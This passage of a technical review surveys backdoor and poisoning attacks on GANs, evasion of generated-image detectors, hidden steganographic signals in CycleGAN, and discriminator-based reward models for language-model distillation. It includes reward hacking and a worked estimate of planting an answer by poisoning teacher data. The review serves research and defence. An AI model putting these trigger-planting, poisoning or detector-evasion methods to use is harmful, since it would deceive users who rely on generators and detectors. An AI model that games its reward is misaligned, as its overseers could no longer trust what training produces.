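Inspecting samples is not much better. Rawat and colleagues proved that noise vectors close enough to the trigger must also produce something odd if the trigger lies within the normal range of the noise, the target looks clearly different from ordinary images, and the generator is continuous. But such vectors can be extremely rare. In their example, the generator misbehaves whenever every value in the noise vector is positive. With 128 values, that happens with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$.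 In the experiments, a million samples brought the defender closer to the target image only for TrAIL on MNIST, and for TrAIL and BAAAN on CIFAR-10.

Guided search worked much better. The defender starts from a random noise vector and uses the gradient to adjust it, bringing the output as close as possible to a suspected target. This recovered the devil from every GAN except those attacked with ReX. However, it requires a good guess at the target, so a defender looking for a devil's face would miss a racist slogan.

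ReX leaves blocks of zeros in the weights, which a defender can find by inspecting the network. But when Rawat and colleagues used it on StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces, the altered layer looked normal. The attack planted a picture of a stop sign. It took less than a day on one graphics processor, compared with a reported 41 days to train StyleGAN.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into the victim's generator, which an insider could do directly. Rawat and colleagues also suggest that the attacker could release the generator with sample code that fixes the random seed. An attacker who knows which noise vectors that seed produces can use one as the trigger, so that any developer who runs the code generates the hidden image.

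None of these studies trained a downstream model on the output. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) targets that step, in which developers add generated images to real ones for training. Its attack plants triggers in the internal representation of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and leaves the labels correct. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps and has no discriminator.

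### A faint perturbation with the label "real"

*VAGUEGAN*, a September 2025 paper by Faisal and Jhuma, gives the discriminator a much larger role. According to their account, it accepts faintly altered images as real and so carries the alteration into the generator. (The method called VagueGAN in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* is unrelated and attacks federated classifiers.)

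Their generator takes an image as input along with the noise. A third network, PoisonerNet, looks at the image and produces a perturbation $\delta$:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta,\,-1,\,1),\qquad |\delta|\le 0.08\ \text{for every pixel}$$

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the limit is 4% of the full range, or about 10 of the usual 256 brightness levels. At each step, the training program perturbs the image with 30% probability and labels it real either way. The discriminator and the generator then train as in an ordinary GAN. PoisonerNet uses the discriminator's score to adjust its perturbations, and penalties keep them small and smooth.

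Faisal and Jhuma's account of the discriminator conflicts with their claim that it extracts nearly the same features from clean and poisoned images. If it also scores them nearly the same, the generator gains almost nothing by reproducing the perturbation. For the generator to learn the pattern from it, the discriminator would have to detect the pattern and give higher scores to images that contain it.

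Discriminators may well do this with other faint patterns. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) describes hiding an identifying code in training images so that people can later trace a generator's output. A decoder recovered the code almost perfectly from images generated by several kinds of model. The paper suggests that discriminators pass on common patterns, including faint ones. But codes hidden with conventional techniques did not transfer at all, so a generator won't necessarily reproduce a pattern just because it is in the training data.

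The experiments in *VAGUEGAN* don't show which of these cases applies. Faisal and Jhuma report no discriminator scores for clean and poisoned images. The training program labels every poisoned image as real, so the discriminator's acceptance of them is built into the design rather than a finding. The generator also receives the perturbed image as input, so it could copy the perturbation to its output without learning anything from the discriminator.

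The formula for PoisonerNet's loss contradicts the text's description of it. The first term, $-\mathrm{BCE}(D(x'),1)$, equals $\log D(x')$, where BCE is the binary cross-entropy. Minimising this term lowers the discriminator's score, but the text says it encourages the discriminator to classify the image as real. If the code follows the formula, PoisonerNet produces something closer to Rudavskyy and Miri's downgrade decoys.

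### What the VagueGAN measurements support

To test for a backdoor, Faisal and Jhuma added a small square to the corner of the input image and measured how much the same corner of the output changed. The average change was 0.0236, or about 3 of 256 brightness levels. They conclude that this confirms a backdoor, but the square was not the perturbation they used in training. They also did not run the test on an unattacked generator. Any generator that takes an image as input may change its output slightly when part of that image changes, so the result is not evidence of a backdoor.

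Faisal and Jhuma also report that poisoned images often looked better than clean ones, which they call "beauty as stealth". They support this with a handful of example pictures and give no FID scores, LPIPS scores or viewer ratings. They had also run the pictures through Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an add-on that makes it follow the outlines of a supplied image. They extracted the outlines with a Canny edge detector for the clean pictures and a Laplacian one, which keeps more faint detail, for the poisoned pictures. This change of detector could account for the entire difference in appearance.

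The same problem affects their claim that the poison transfers to diffusion models. They conclude that the perturbation survived Stable Diffusion and influenced the final picture, but they did not measure it there. A proper test would keep the edge detector, text prompt and random seed the same and change only the perturbation.

Another limitation is that the GAN trained on a single image, so even a clean discriminator had only one real example to learn from. The paper also lists experiments on CelebA and CIFAR-10 with several perturbation limits and poisoning rates, but does not break down the results by dataset or setting. It shows that researchers can build such a training loop and keep it stable, but does not establish that the discriminator transmits the perturbation or that the generator contains a backdoor.

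### Spectral signatures

Faisal and Jhuma's evidence that the poison is hard to detect comes from a method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed for classifiers. Tran and colleagues start by training a classifier on the suspect data and recording its internal features $R(x_i)$ for every image $x_i$ with a given label. They then find the direction $v$ in which these features vary most and give each image the score

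$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the features. If poisoned images form a separate group, they pull $v$ towards themselves and get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the classifier. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups separate reliably if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of either group in any direction.

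The CIFAR-10 attacks added 250 or 500 marked and mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In a selection of them, the classifier misclassified 74% to almost 100% of marked test images. One round of removal left no poisoned images in most cases and 57 in the worst. After retraining, the error on marked images was within one percentage point of a clean classifier's.

The method works because the mark is the only evidence for the wrong label, so the classifier amplifies it. The method failed when applied to raw pixels. It can also fail on classifiers when the attacker hides the trigger more carefully. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used it to search for 100 poisoned images among 800, and most tests found none, even though the researchers had specified which class to check.

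Faisal and Jhuma applied the detector to the discriminator's features and flagged the top 10% of samples. Of the flagged samples, 30% were poisoned, and the detector caught 10.5% of all the poisoned ones. With a poisoning rate of 30%, flagging samples at random would give almost the same figures, 30% and 10%.

The defence fails here, which also weakens the paper's explanation. A discriminator that used the perturbation to recognise real images would be expected to amplify it, as Jin and Li's discriminator must have done with the patch at the malicious hospital. Poisoned images would then tend to stand out in its features. The result is not conclusive, because PoisonerNet's perturbations vary and may not line up in one direction. Faisal and Jhuma also collected the features during training, so the direction of greatest variation may reflect changes in the discriminator itself.

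### Pruning and retraining

A defender who can't find a hidden output may still be able to remove it. Rawat and colleagues tried pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond least to ordinary noise. Pruning half the neurons in one layer of the MNIST generators spoiled the devil's face for TrAIL, ReD and ReX with little effect on ordinary digits, but BAAAN's hidden output survived.

Rawat and colleagues removed the hidden output in all four attacks by training a new generator to copy the suspect one on ordinary noise only, so it never saw the trigger. The squared distance between its output at the trigger and the devil's face rose from below 0.5 to 980 for TrAIL, 1,418 for BAAAN and over 2,300 for ReD and ReX. Ordinary images changed by only 12 to 24 on the same scale. But retraining takes computation and expertise that a developer who downloads a finished generator may not have, and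 they did not try it on anything as large as StyleGAN.

Training a new model to copy the suspect model would not help against the version of Ding and colleagues' attack that has no trigger, because the new model would learn to turn red lights green from the suspect model's output on ordinary street scenes. Ding and colleagues tried pruning their rain-removal model, but this damaged rain removal without fully eliminating the hidden task. Some pruned models turned the red light black instead of green. They also sorted the training images into two clusters by the model's internal features, but each cluster contained about half of the poisoned images.

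They suggest training on small random crops instead of whole photographs. Unless a trigger sat close to the object it affects, the two would rarely appear in the same crop, and the attacker would need more poisoned images. In preliminary tests, however, they could still plant by-products in some models without adding much more poisoned data.

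## Inputs crafted to fool the discriminator

An attacker can look for inputs that the discriminator misjudges, without tampering with the training data, labels or feedback. The generator may find such inputs during training because it follows the same gradient an attacker would use. After training, an outsider may look for them if the discriminator serves as a detector.

### Higher scores without better images

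A discriminator combines evidence from every pixel, so tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in its score. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose a fake has a raw score of −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of being real, and the score changes at a rate of 0.05 per unit change in any one value. Shifting every value by one brightness level (1/255) in the favourable direction, a change nobody would see, raises the raw score by $3072\times0.05/255\approx0.6$ and the probability to 40%.

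The generator can learn weights that add a pattern that fools the discriminator to many images. Liu and Hsieh (2018) argued in *Rob-GAN* that this slows training. Once the discriminator has learned to reject one pattern, the generator can find another without making the images more realistic. Language models can exploit a learned reward in a similar way.

Their argument uses two constants. $L_D$ is the most that the discriminator's score can change per unit change in the image, and $L_G$ is the most that the image can change per unit change in the generator's weights $w$. To take a fake from a score near 0 to a score near 1, the generator's weights must move far enough that

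$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

If $L_D$ is large, a very small step may be enough, and a step that small is unlikely to have improved the images much. Liu and Hsieh treat the size of the step as proportional to the right-hand side of the inequality, but the inequality only gives a minimum, so the generator may take a larger step even if a very small one would be enough.

In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that generators trained on CIFAR-10 could fool the discriminator with small changes that didn't make their images more realistic. They measured the share of generated images that the discriminator scored as fake even though it scored as real a very similar image that the generator could also produce. This share was large and unstable for several kinds of GAN. However, some of the fakes may have been so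 close to the decision boundary that a small genuine improvement would also have changed their score to real.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

The most direct protection is to limit the discriminator's sensitivity. Its raw score $s$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if, for any two images,

$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ then moves the score by at most $L\varepsilon$. In the example above, $L$ is at least $0.05\sqrt{3072}\approx2.8$. If $L$ were 1, the same shift of one brightness level, which has length $\sqrt{3072}/255\approx0.22$, could raise the score only from −1 to −0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. Reaching the decision boundary at 0 would require a perturbation of length at least 1, so a PGD attack limited to less than 4.6 brightness levels per value could not succeed.

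This guarantee weakens quickly as images get larger. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values, and changing each of them by 0.6 of a brightness level gives a perturbation of length 1. A detector is protected by a large gap between the fake's score and the boundary, relative to $L$, so a low $L$ alone is not enough. Dividing every score by ten also divides $L$ by ten, but it leaves the decision boundary where it was, so the same perturbations still work.

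*Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) notes that most successful GANs used either spectral normalisation or some form of gradient penalty. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. Neither the normalised layers nor the common ReLU activation can stretch a perturbation, so a simple stack of them has an $L$ of at most 1. This bound holds for every input if the training program estimates the stretching factors accurately.

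The gradient penalty relies on the fact that $L$ is at most 1 exactly when the gradient's length is at most 1 everywhere. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), which introduced the version used in WGAN-GP, calls it intractable to enforce this everywhere. Training instead adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big(\lVert\nabla s(\hat x)\rVert-1\big)^2$$

where each $\hat x$ is a random point on a straight line between a real sample and a generated one.

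The gradient penalty can miss directions in which the score changes quickly. Suppose that samples have two coordinates, that all real and generated samples lie on the line $x_2=0$, and that the critic computes $s=x_1+50x_2^2$. The gradient is $(1,0)$ everywhere on that line, so the penalty is zero no matter how many points are checked during training. But moving a sample by 0.2 in the second coordinate raises its score by 2, ten times the change that $L=1$ would allow. An attacker who alters an image can move it off the lines checked in training in thousands of directions. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) also objected that the penalty leaves significant parts of the input space unexamined, and proposed an additional consistency term.

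### Training on perturbed images

Another way to harden a discriminator is to attack it during training. In Liu and Hsieh's Rob-GAN, projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbs each real image to increase the discriminator's loss, and the discriminator trains on these perturbed images and ordinary generated ones. The discriminator also predicts each image's class, as in AC-GAN. On 143 ImageNet classes, adding the attack made training converge three to seven times faster. The generator surpassed the Inception Score of a strong GAN with spectral normalisation within 25 epochs on 64×64 images and 50 epochs on 128×128 images. This score rewards recognisable and varied images.

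Liu and Hsieh also reported a more robust discriminator, but they measured how well it identified the class of an image, not how well it separated real from fake. Under a PGD attack of about four brightness levels, their fine-tuned network classified 13.7% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 8.3% for a classifier given the same kind of adversarial training without a GAN.

They also found that adversarial training protects the training images much better than new ones. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss's sensitivity to small changes settled at a low level on the training set but kept growing on the test set. Adding generated images to the training data narrowed the resulting gap in accuracy. This matters for a detector because an outsider will present images it has never seen.

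Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, kept the training images unchanged and added a consistency penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert<\delta}\big(D(G(z))-D(G(z)+v)\big)^2$$

where $D$ is the raw score. The penalty is large when a small perturbation $v$ can change the score of a generated image. For a small $\delta$, the worst perturbation follows the gradient, and the penalty is approximately $\delta^2\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2$. It is therefore close to a gradient penalty that applies at the generated images and pulls the gradient towards 0 instead of 1. A second version, robust feature matching, compares the discriminator's last hidden features instead of its scores and also limits the size of its output weights.

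They proved that if small perturbations of the fakes change the discriminator's loss by less than $\varepsilon$ on average, those perturbations also change the generator's objective by less than $\varepsilon$, even when the discriminator adapts to them. This average robustness is enough to give the generator a smooth objective, but it does not guarantee protection against an outsider, who needs only one image that fools the discriminator.

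Li and colleagues combined the two ideas in direct adversarial training (DAT). DAT perturbs real images to move the discriminator's output toward its average for fakes, and perturbs fakes to move the output toward its average for real images. The discriminator then trains on both. To a first-order approximation, this acts as a gradient penalty on samples the discriminator judges correctly. On samples it misjudges, the penalty's sign changes, so training favors a larger gradient, which should help the discriminator correct its mistake.

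DAT lowered FID from 19.8 to 17.9 for a GAN with spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10, and by 13% for another GAN on photographs of bedrooms. It hardly changed the FID of a third GAN on CIFAR-10 (17.71 to 17.69).

Both studies compared several methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives Zhou and Krähenbühl's FID first and Li and colleagues' second.

| Method | Original loss | Least-squares loss | Wasserstein loss |
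|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 34.3 / 30.2 | 32.0 / 25.2 | 41.6 / 29.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 30.2 / 27.8 | 29.7 / 24.4 | 26.2 / 26.0 |
| Consistency penalty on scores | 24.1 / 29.4 | 27.4 / 26.5 | 28.4 / 27.3 |
| Robust feature matching | 24.5 / 27.9 | 25.2 / 26.1 | 24.9 / 26.8 |
| DAT | – / 27.0 | – / 24.4 | – / 25.7 |

In Zhou and Krähenbühl's experiments, robust feature matching clearly beat the gradient penalty. It gave the best FID in 37 of 55 randomly chosen training setups and the worst in only three. But when Li and colleagues ran the published code with different settings, the consistency penalties did worse than the gradient penalty throughout, and with the least-squares loss they did worse than no regularisation. DAT's lead over the gradient penalty was small, at most 0.8. Hardening the discriminator usually helps the generator, but these two studies don't establish which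 method is best.

Better images are also only indirect evidence that a discriminator is hard to fool. Li and colleagues measured the difficulty directly on handwritten digits. Without DAT, PGD needed an average of 3.2 steps to get a fake accepted and 3.9 to get a real image rejected. With DAT, those averages rose to 37.4 and 7.4, so getting a real digit rejected remained fairly easy. Li and colleagues write that the number of steps fell, which contradicts these figures. The fakes came from an unfinished generator, so better ones would presumably need fewer steps.

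### Signals that pass through the discriminator unnoticed

Training can also lead a generator to add faint patterns that don't raise its score. CycleGAN translates images between two collections, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs. One generator turns photographs into maps, another turns maps into photographs, and each collection has its own discriminator. Another loss penalizes differences between the original photograph and the one produced by translating it into a map and back.

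*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that when one generator converted aerial photographs to maps and a second converted them back, the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map contains much less information than a photograph. In one case, the second generator restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked plain grey on the map. The first generator had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint signal that varied rapidly from pixel to pixel. This signal lowered the reconstruction loss, and the discriminator did not penalise it enough to stop it.

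Chu and colleagues located the signal by adding noise to the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as noise of any strength could, and ordinary JPEG compression of the maps destroyed the reconstructions. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, so most of the information was in fine detail rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

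The same sensitivity allows an outsider to control the second generator's output. Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a map until the second generator produced an aerial photograph of their choice. This worked for almost any map, and the altered map looked unchanged. Training made the second generator easier to attack, with smaller and smaller changes needed, because the first generator relied on its response to faint signals. Chu and colleagues warned that any loss that passes one network's output through another could have this effect, and gave GANs as an example.

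Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the discriminator misses the signal because it never sees a real and a fake version of the same scene, which makes the task too hard. They tried two defences. One adds random noise to the translated image before the second generator receives it, which makes a faint signal unreliable. The other adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives the original image and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the fake.

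One test measured how much a model relied on hidden information. It replaced every colour in the translated image with the nearest one from the permitted palette, which erases faint signals but keeps the visible content, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. For video game frames translated into maps of roads, cars and buildings, the error rose by 27.4 with ordinary CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the guess discriminator. For aerial photographs, the rises were 21.8, 12.3 and 7.5, in the same order.

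The translations improved less. The accuracy of the video game maps rose from 22.6% to 24.0% with noise and to 23.7% with the guess discriminator, while a model trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. The guess discriminator also left some information hidden, such as road markings. A model can rely less on hidden signals and still translate poorly. MUNIT, another model, had a rise of only 2.5 on the video game frames, but its accuracy was 12.6%.

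### Discriminators kept as detectors

Developers usually discard the discriminator after training, but some keep it to recognise unusual inputs. ALOCC, a method for detecting anomalies, trains only on normal images. An autoencoder serves as the generator and learns to restore images from noisy copies, while a discriminator learns to tell the restored images from real ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the trained system restores a new image and the discriminator scores the result, with a low score indicating an anomaly.

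A discriminator kept from an ordinary GAN has a basic weakness as a detector of fakes. Its optimal score is $p/(p+g)$, where $p$ and $g$ are the densities of the real data and the generator's output, so the score approaches one half everywhere as the generator improves. For an image that neither the real data nor its own generator would produce, the formula gives $0/0$, and training does not determine the score. Fakes from another generator may well be such images. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022) describes a study that combined several GAN discriminators to detect deepfake videos and concluded that the approach was not viable, even without an attacker.

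Few studies test evasion directly. The survey *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) describes researchers who kept a GAN's discriminator as a defence against adversarial attacks, using it to separate real inputs from fake ones. They then fooled it with the fast gradient sign method, which requires access to the discriminator's gradient.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) tested several anomaly detectors, including one based on a GAN. Its PGD attack changed each pixel by less than 2/255, making defective products look normal to the detectors and normal ones look defective. On pictures of toothbrushes, the area under the curve (AUC) fell to as low as 0. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random defective item a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so at 0 every normal item scores higher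 than every defective one. Most of the detectors were not based on GANs, so the study does not isolate the effect of the discriminator.

### Detectors trained separately

Most current detectors of generated images are classifiers trained on collections of real and generated images, not discriminators used to train a generator. One widely used detector learned from the output of ProGAN, a GAN, but is a standard image classifier rather than ProGAN's discriminator. A separate detector can learn from many generators at once, and its scores do not drift towards one half as a generator learns to fool it. But it is still a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradient to craft images that it misclassifies.

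In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested how well such detectors withstand adversarial examples. They used PGD to perturb real photographs and images from four text-to-image diffusion models. Before the attack, their best detector had an AUC of 0.99. Several others did poorly on unaltered images until the researchers retrained them. For example, retraining raised the AUC of the detector originally trained on ProGAN from 0.46, which is worse than guessing, to 0.99.

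In the main test by Eddoubi and colleagues, the attacker has no access to the target detector. The attacker uses PGD to raise the average loss of seven other detectors, expecting that a pattern that fools all of them will also fool an unfamiliar one. Each value in the image could change by up to 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels. The attack lowered the performance of every detector they evaluated outside the group of seven, and they concluded that no current detector was reliably robust to such transferred attacks. In one example, a commercial detector classified an image as fake with 70% confidence before the attack and as real with 91% confidence after it, although the perturbation was made using a different, publicly available detector.

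The images were 256×256 pixels, so even the smallest limit allows a perturbation of length $8\sqrt{196608}/255\approx13.9$. A detector with $L=1$ could guarantee the right answer only for fakes that it scored below −13.9. Changes at the largest limit, an eighth of the full brightness range, may be visible. Eddoubi and colleagues saved the altered images without lossy compression. Such compression can weaken transferred attacks, so an altered image might be easier to detect after being compressed for sharing on social media.

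*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Farid had earlier reduced a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22 using only a substitute for it. The paper extends this finding to training-free detectors, which check how accurately an image generator can reconstruct a picture.

Training a model on adversarial examples doesn't necessarily stop them from fooling it. In *NAttack!*, Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020) used a GAN to produce training data for a network intrusion detector. They included adversarial examples in its training but could still break it with adversarial attacks.

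These results make it likely that a discriminator retained after GAN training would also fail against a determined attacker, but they don't measure how easily it would fail. Eddoubi and colleagues left GAN images out of their dataset because diffusion models produce better images and are more widely used. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated such a test on retained discriminators.

### The cost of hardening, and poisoned data

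Hardening the discriminator takes extra computation. A ten-step PGD attack needs about ten extra forward and ten extra backward passes through the discriminator for every batch it perturbs. DAT usually takes one step, so it needs much less computation. A gradient penalty requires second derivatives, while spectral normalisation mostly avoids extra passes.

Hardening the discriminator too much also makes it less useful for training the generator. Li and colleagues found that a penalty pulling the gradient towards 0 at every sample raised a Wasserstein GAN's FID from 29.4 to 43.1. DAT worked best on CIFAR-10 at a moderate strength. Perturbing only real images, as Rob-GAN does, improved FID from 19.8 to 19.5, while perturbing both real and generated images improved it to 17.9. When they perturbed generated images during the generator's updates, training collapsed and FID rose to 309.

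None of the three hardening studies trained on poisoned data. Xu and colleagues tested a different restriction, weight clipping, but against altered feedback. The closest evidence on poisoned images is mixed. WGAN-GP, which has a gradient penalty, was the most vulnerable GAN in Rudavskyy and Miri's decoy experiments, but it reduced the damage from Jin and Li's patched images.

A limit on sensitivity applies equally to decoys and genuine images. If the discriminator has learned to give a decoy a raw score of 2, and $L$ is 1, every image within a distance of 1 from the decoy must score at least 1. The same limit that stops a small perturbation from getting a rejected fake accepted also keeps scores high for images near the decoy.

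## Discriminators as reward models for language, music and video models

Developers often finish training a generative model with reinforcement learning. A second network, called a reward model, scores the generator's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually train the reward model once and then freeze it. The generator can then drift towards outputs that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. Image generators similarly exploit small patterns that a discriminator misjudges.

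In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried using a discriminator as the reward model and training it alongside the generator. The discriminator compares the generator's output with a reference set, such as human-written stories or another model's answers. Anyone who can alter the reference set can therefore influence the reward.

### Learning from a teacher's answers

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method for training small language models (students) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). GAD needs only the teacher's text. Many older methods also need the probabilities the teacher assigns to each word, which companies often keep private.

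The student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that gives each answer a single score. For every prompt $x$, it receives the teacher's answer $y_T$ and the student's answer $y_S$, and trains to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the teacher's score and the student's. It is 0.31 when the teacher's answer scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

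The discriminator's gradient can't pass back to the student as it does in an image GAN, because the student chooses each word at random from a list. Ye and colleagues therefore used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs only the scores. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, the discriminator gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_8$, and each answer receives an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

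The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for moving far from a reference model. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer. Before this stage, both networks warm up for one pass over the data, in which the student trains directly on the teacher's answers.

Ye and colleagues had GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, answer 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They compared GAD with ordinary supervised training on the same answers. GPT-4o judged the results on 500 other prompts, on a scale where 50 means parity with its own reference answers. The teacher scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens (words or parts of words).

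| Student | Score before | Supervised training | GAD | Average length before → with GAD (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 → 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 → 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 → 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 → 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 → 395 |

GAD also beat supervised training on three sets of prompts from other sources. For almost every pair of models, human judges preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the comparisons and the alternative's in fewer than 30%. But without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below supervised training. The Qwen 3B student scored 47.8 with a 7B discriminator, down from 48.9 with a 3B one.

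### What an ideal discriminator rewards

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the reward that a perfect discriminator would give. Fix a prompt, and let $\tau(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the answer $y$. The discriminator can meet two answers A and B as a pair in two ways. Either A came from the teacher and B from the student, which happens with probability $\tau(A)\,\pi(B)$, or the reverse, with probability $\tau(B)\,\pi(A)$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds:

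$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{\tau(A)\,\pi(B)}{\tau(B)\,\pi(A)}$$

A single formula satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\tau(y)}{\pi(y)}+c$$

The constant $c$ can differ between prompts but has no effect, because GRPO subtracts each group's average score. The logarithm is the raw score of an optimal GAN discriminator, with the teacher in place of the real data. An answer gets a high reward when the teacher gives it more often than the student does, whether or not it is good.

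The denominator is the distribution of the student answers that the discriminator trains on. In GAD, these all come from the current student, so the ideal reward changes with every update. Ma and colleagues instead took half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, so the denominator averages the current student and its recent versions. GRPO still rewards only new answers.

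This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD in tests with two students and three AI judges. The gain was positive in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, although the combinations are not independent because they share prompts. In one pair of training runs, Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer. Its accuracy fell below 50%, meaning that it preferred the student's answer more often than the teacher's, in six checks with GAD and one with the pool.

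### Replacing 1% of the teacher's answers

The formula makes it possible to estimate the effect of poisoned teacher data. What follows is a calculation, not an experiment. Suppose the teacher and the student both give a certain answer with probability 0.001. Its ideal reward is $\log 1=0$ (taking $c=0$). An attacker then replaces 1% of the teacher's answers with it, which raises its share of the reference data to

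$$0.99\times0.001+0.01=0.01099$$

and its reward to $\log(0.01099/0.001)\approx2.4$. The rewards for other answers barely change. GRPO makes the planted answer more likely, and its reward falls as the student gives it more often:

| Student's share of the planted answer | Ideal reward, clean data | Ideal reward, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.5% | −1.61 | 0.79 |
| 1.1% | −2.40 | 0 |
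| 5% | −3.91 | −1.52 |

A perfect student would settle at about 1.1%, just as a generator trained on contaminated data reproduces the contamination at equilibrium. If the discriminator were frozen at the start, the planted answer would keep its reward of 2.4 however often the student gave it. A student that maximised this reward alone would eventually give only that answer.

Chance would affect how quickly the student learned the planted answer. If the student gave that answer with a probability of 0.001, only 0.8% of groups of eight would contain it, and GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that the student never gives. When the answer appeared, the size of its reward might hardly matter. If the other seven answers had equal scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation would give the planted answer an advantage of about 2.5 whether its reward was 2.4 or 0.24.

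GAD's warm-up can plant the attacker's answer before adversarial training begins, because it trains the student directly on the poisoned answers. A student that fitted them perfectly would already give the planted answer 1.1% of the time when adversarial training began. The discriminator would then give the planted answer a reward of zero, so adversarial training would not remove it. Ma and colleagues' pool would not change this outcome, because the current student and its recent versions are the same once training has settled.

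A real student might instead ignore the planted answer. When the reward is $\log(\tau/\pi)$, the student's average reward is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\tau)$, and dropping an answer with a 1.1% share reduces it by only 0.011. In a small simulation, Ye and colleagues trained a student with a single peak to imitate a teacher with several. Under GAD, the student concentrated on the peaks it could reach, while supervised training spread it over all the outcomes. A student might similarly drop a planted answer that fits poorly with its usual behaviour.

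### Exploitation without an attacker

The calculation suggests that updating the discriminator should also restrain a student that finds a flaw by itself, since any answer that becomes more common than in the reference data loses its reward. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator for two passes on answers from a student that had finished its warm-up, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator instead, they saw no reward hacking for the rest of training.

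Length may still have affected GAD's results. On the main test set, all five students wrote longer answers after GAD than before, and the 14B student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by GPT-4o score, considering only versions whose answers were of acceptable length. This rule would exclude versions with the most obvious form of reward hacking.

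*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play chords along with a live melody without hearing the coming notes. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in collections of pop and folk songs. It adds $-\log(1-D)$ to the reward, where $D$ is its estimate of the probability that the chords come from the collections.

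For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once every five steps. After that, they updated it only when the rewards it had recently given averaged more than 1, which happens once the model fools it fairly often. The table gives results on test melodies, averaged over three training runs. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

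| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the discriminator | 0.477 | 20.9 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 25.5 |
| Human-composed chords | 0.727 | 27.9 |

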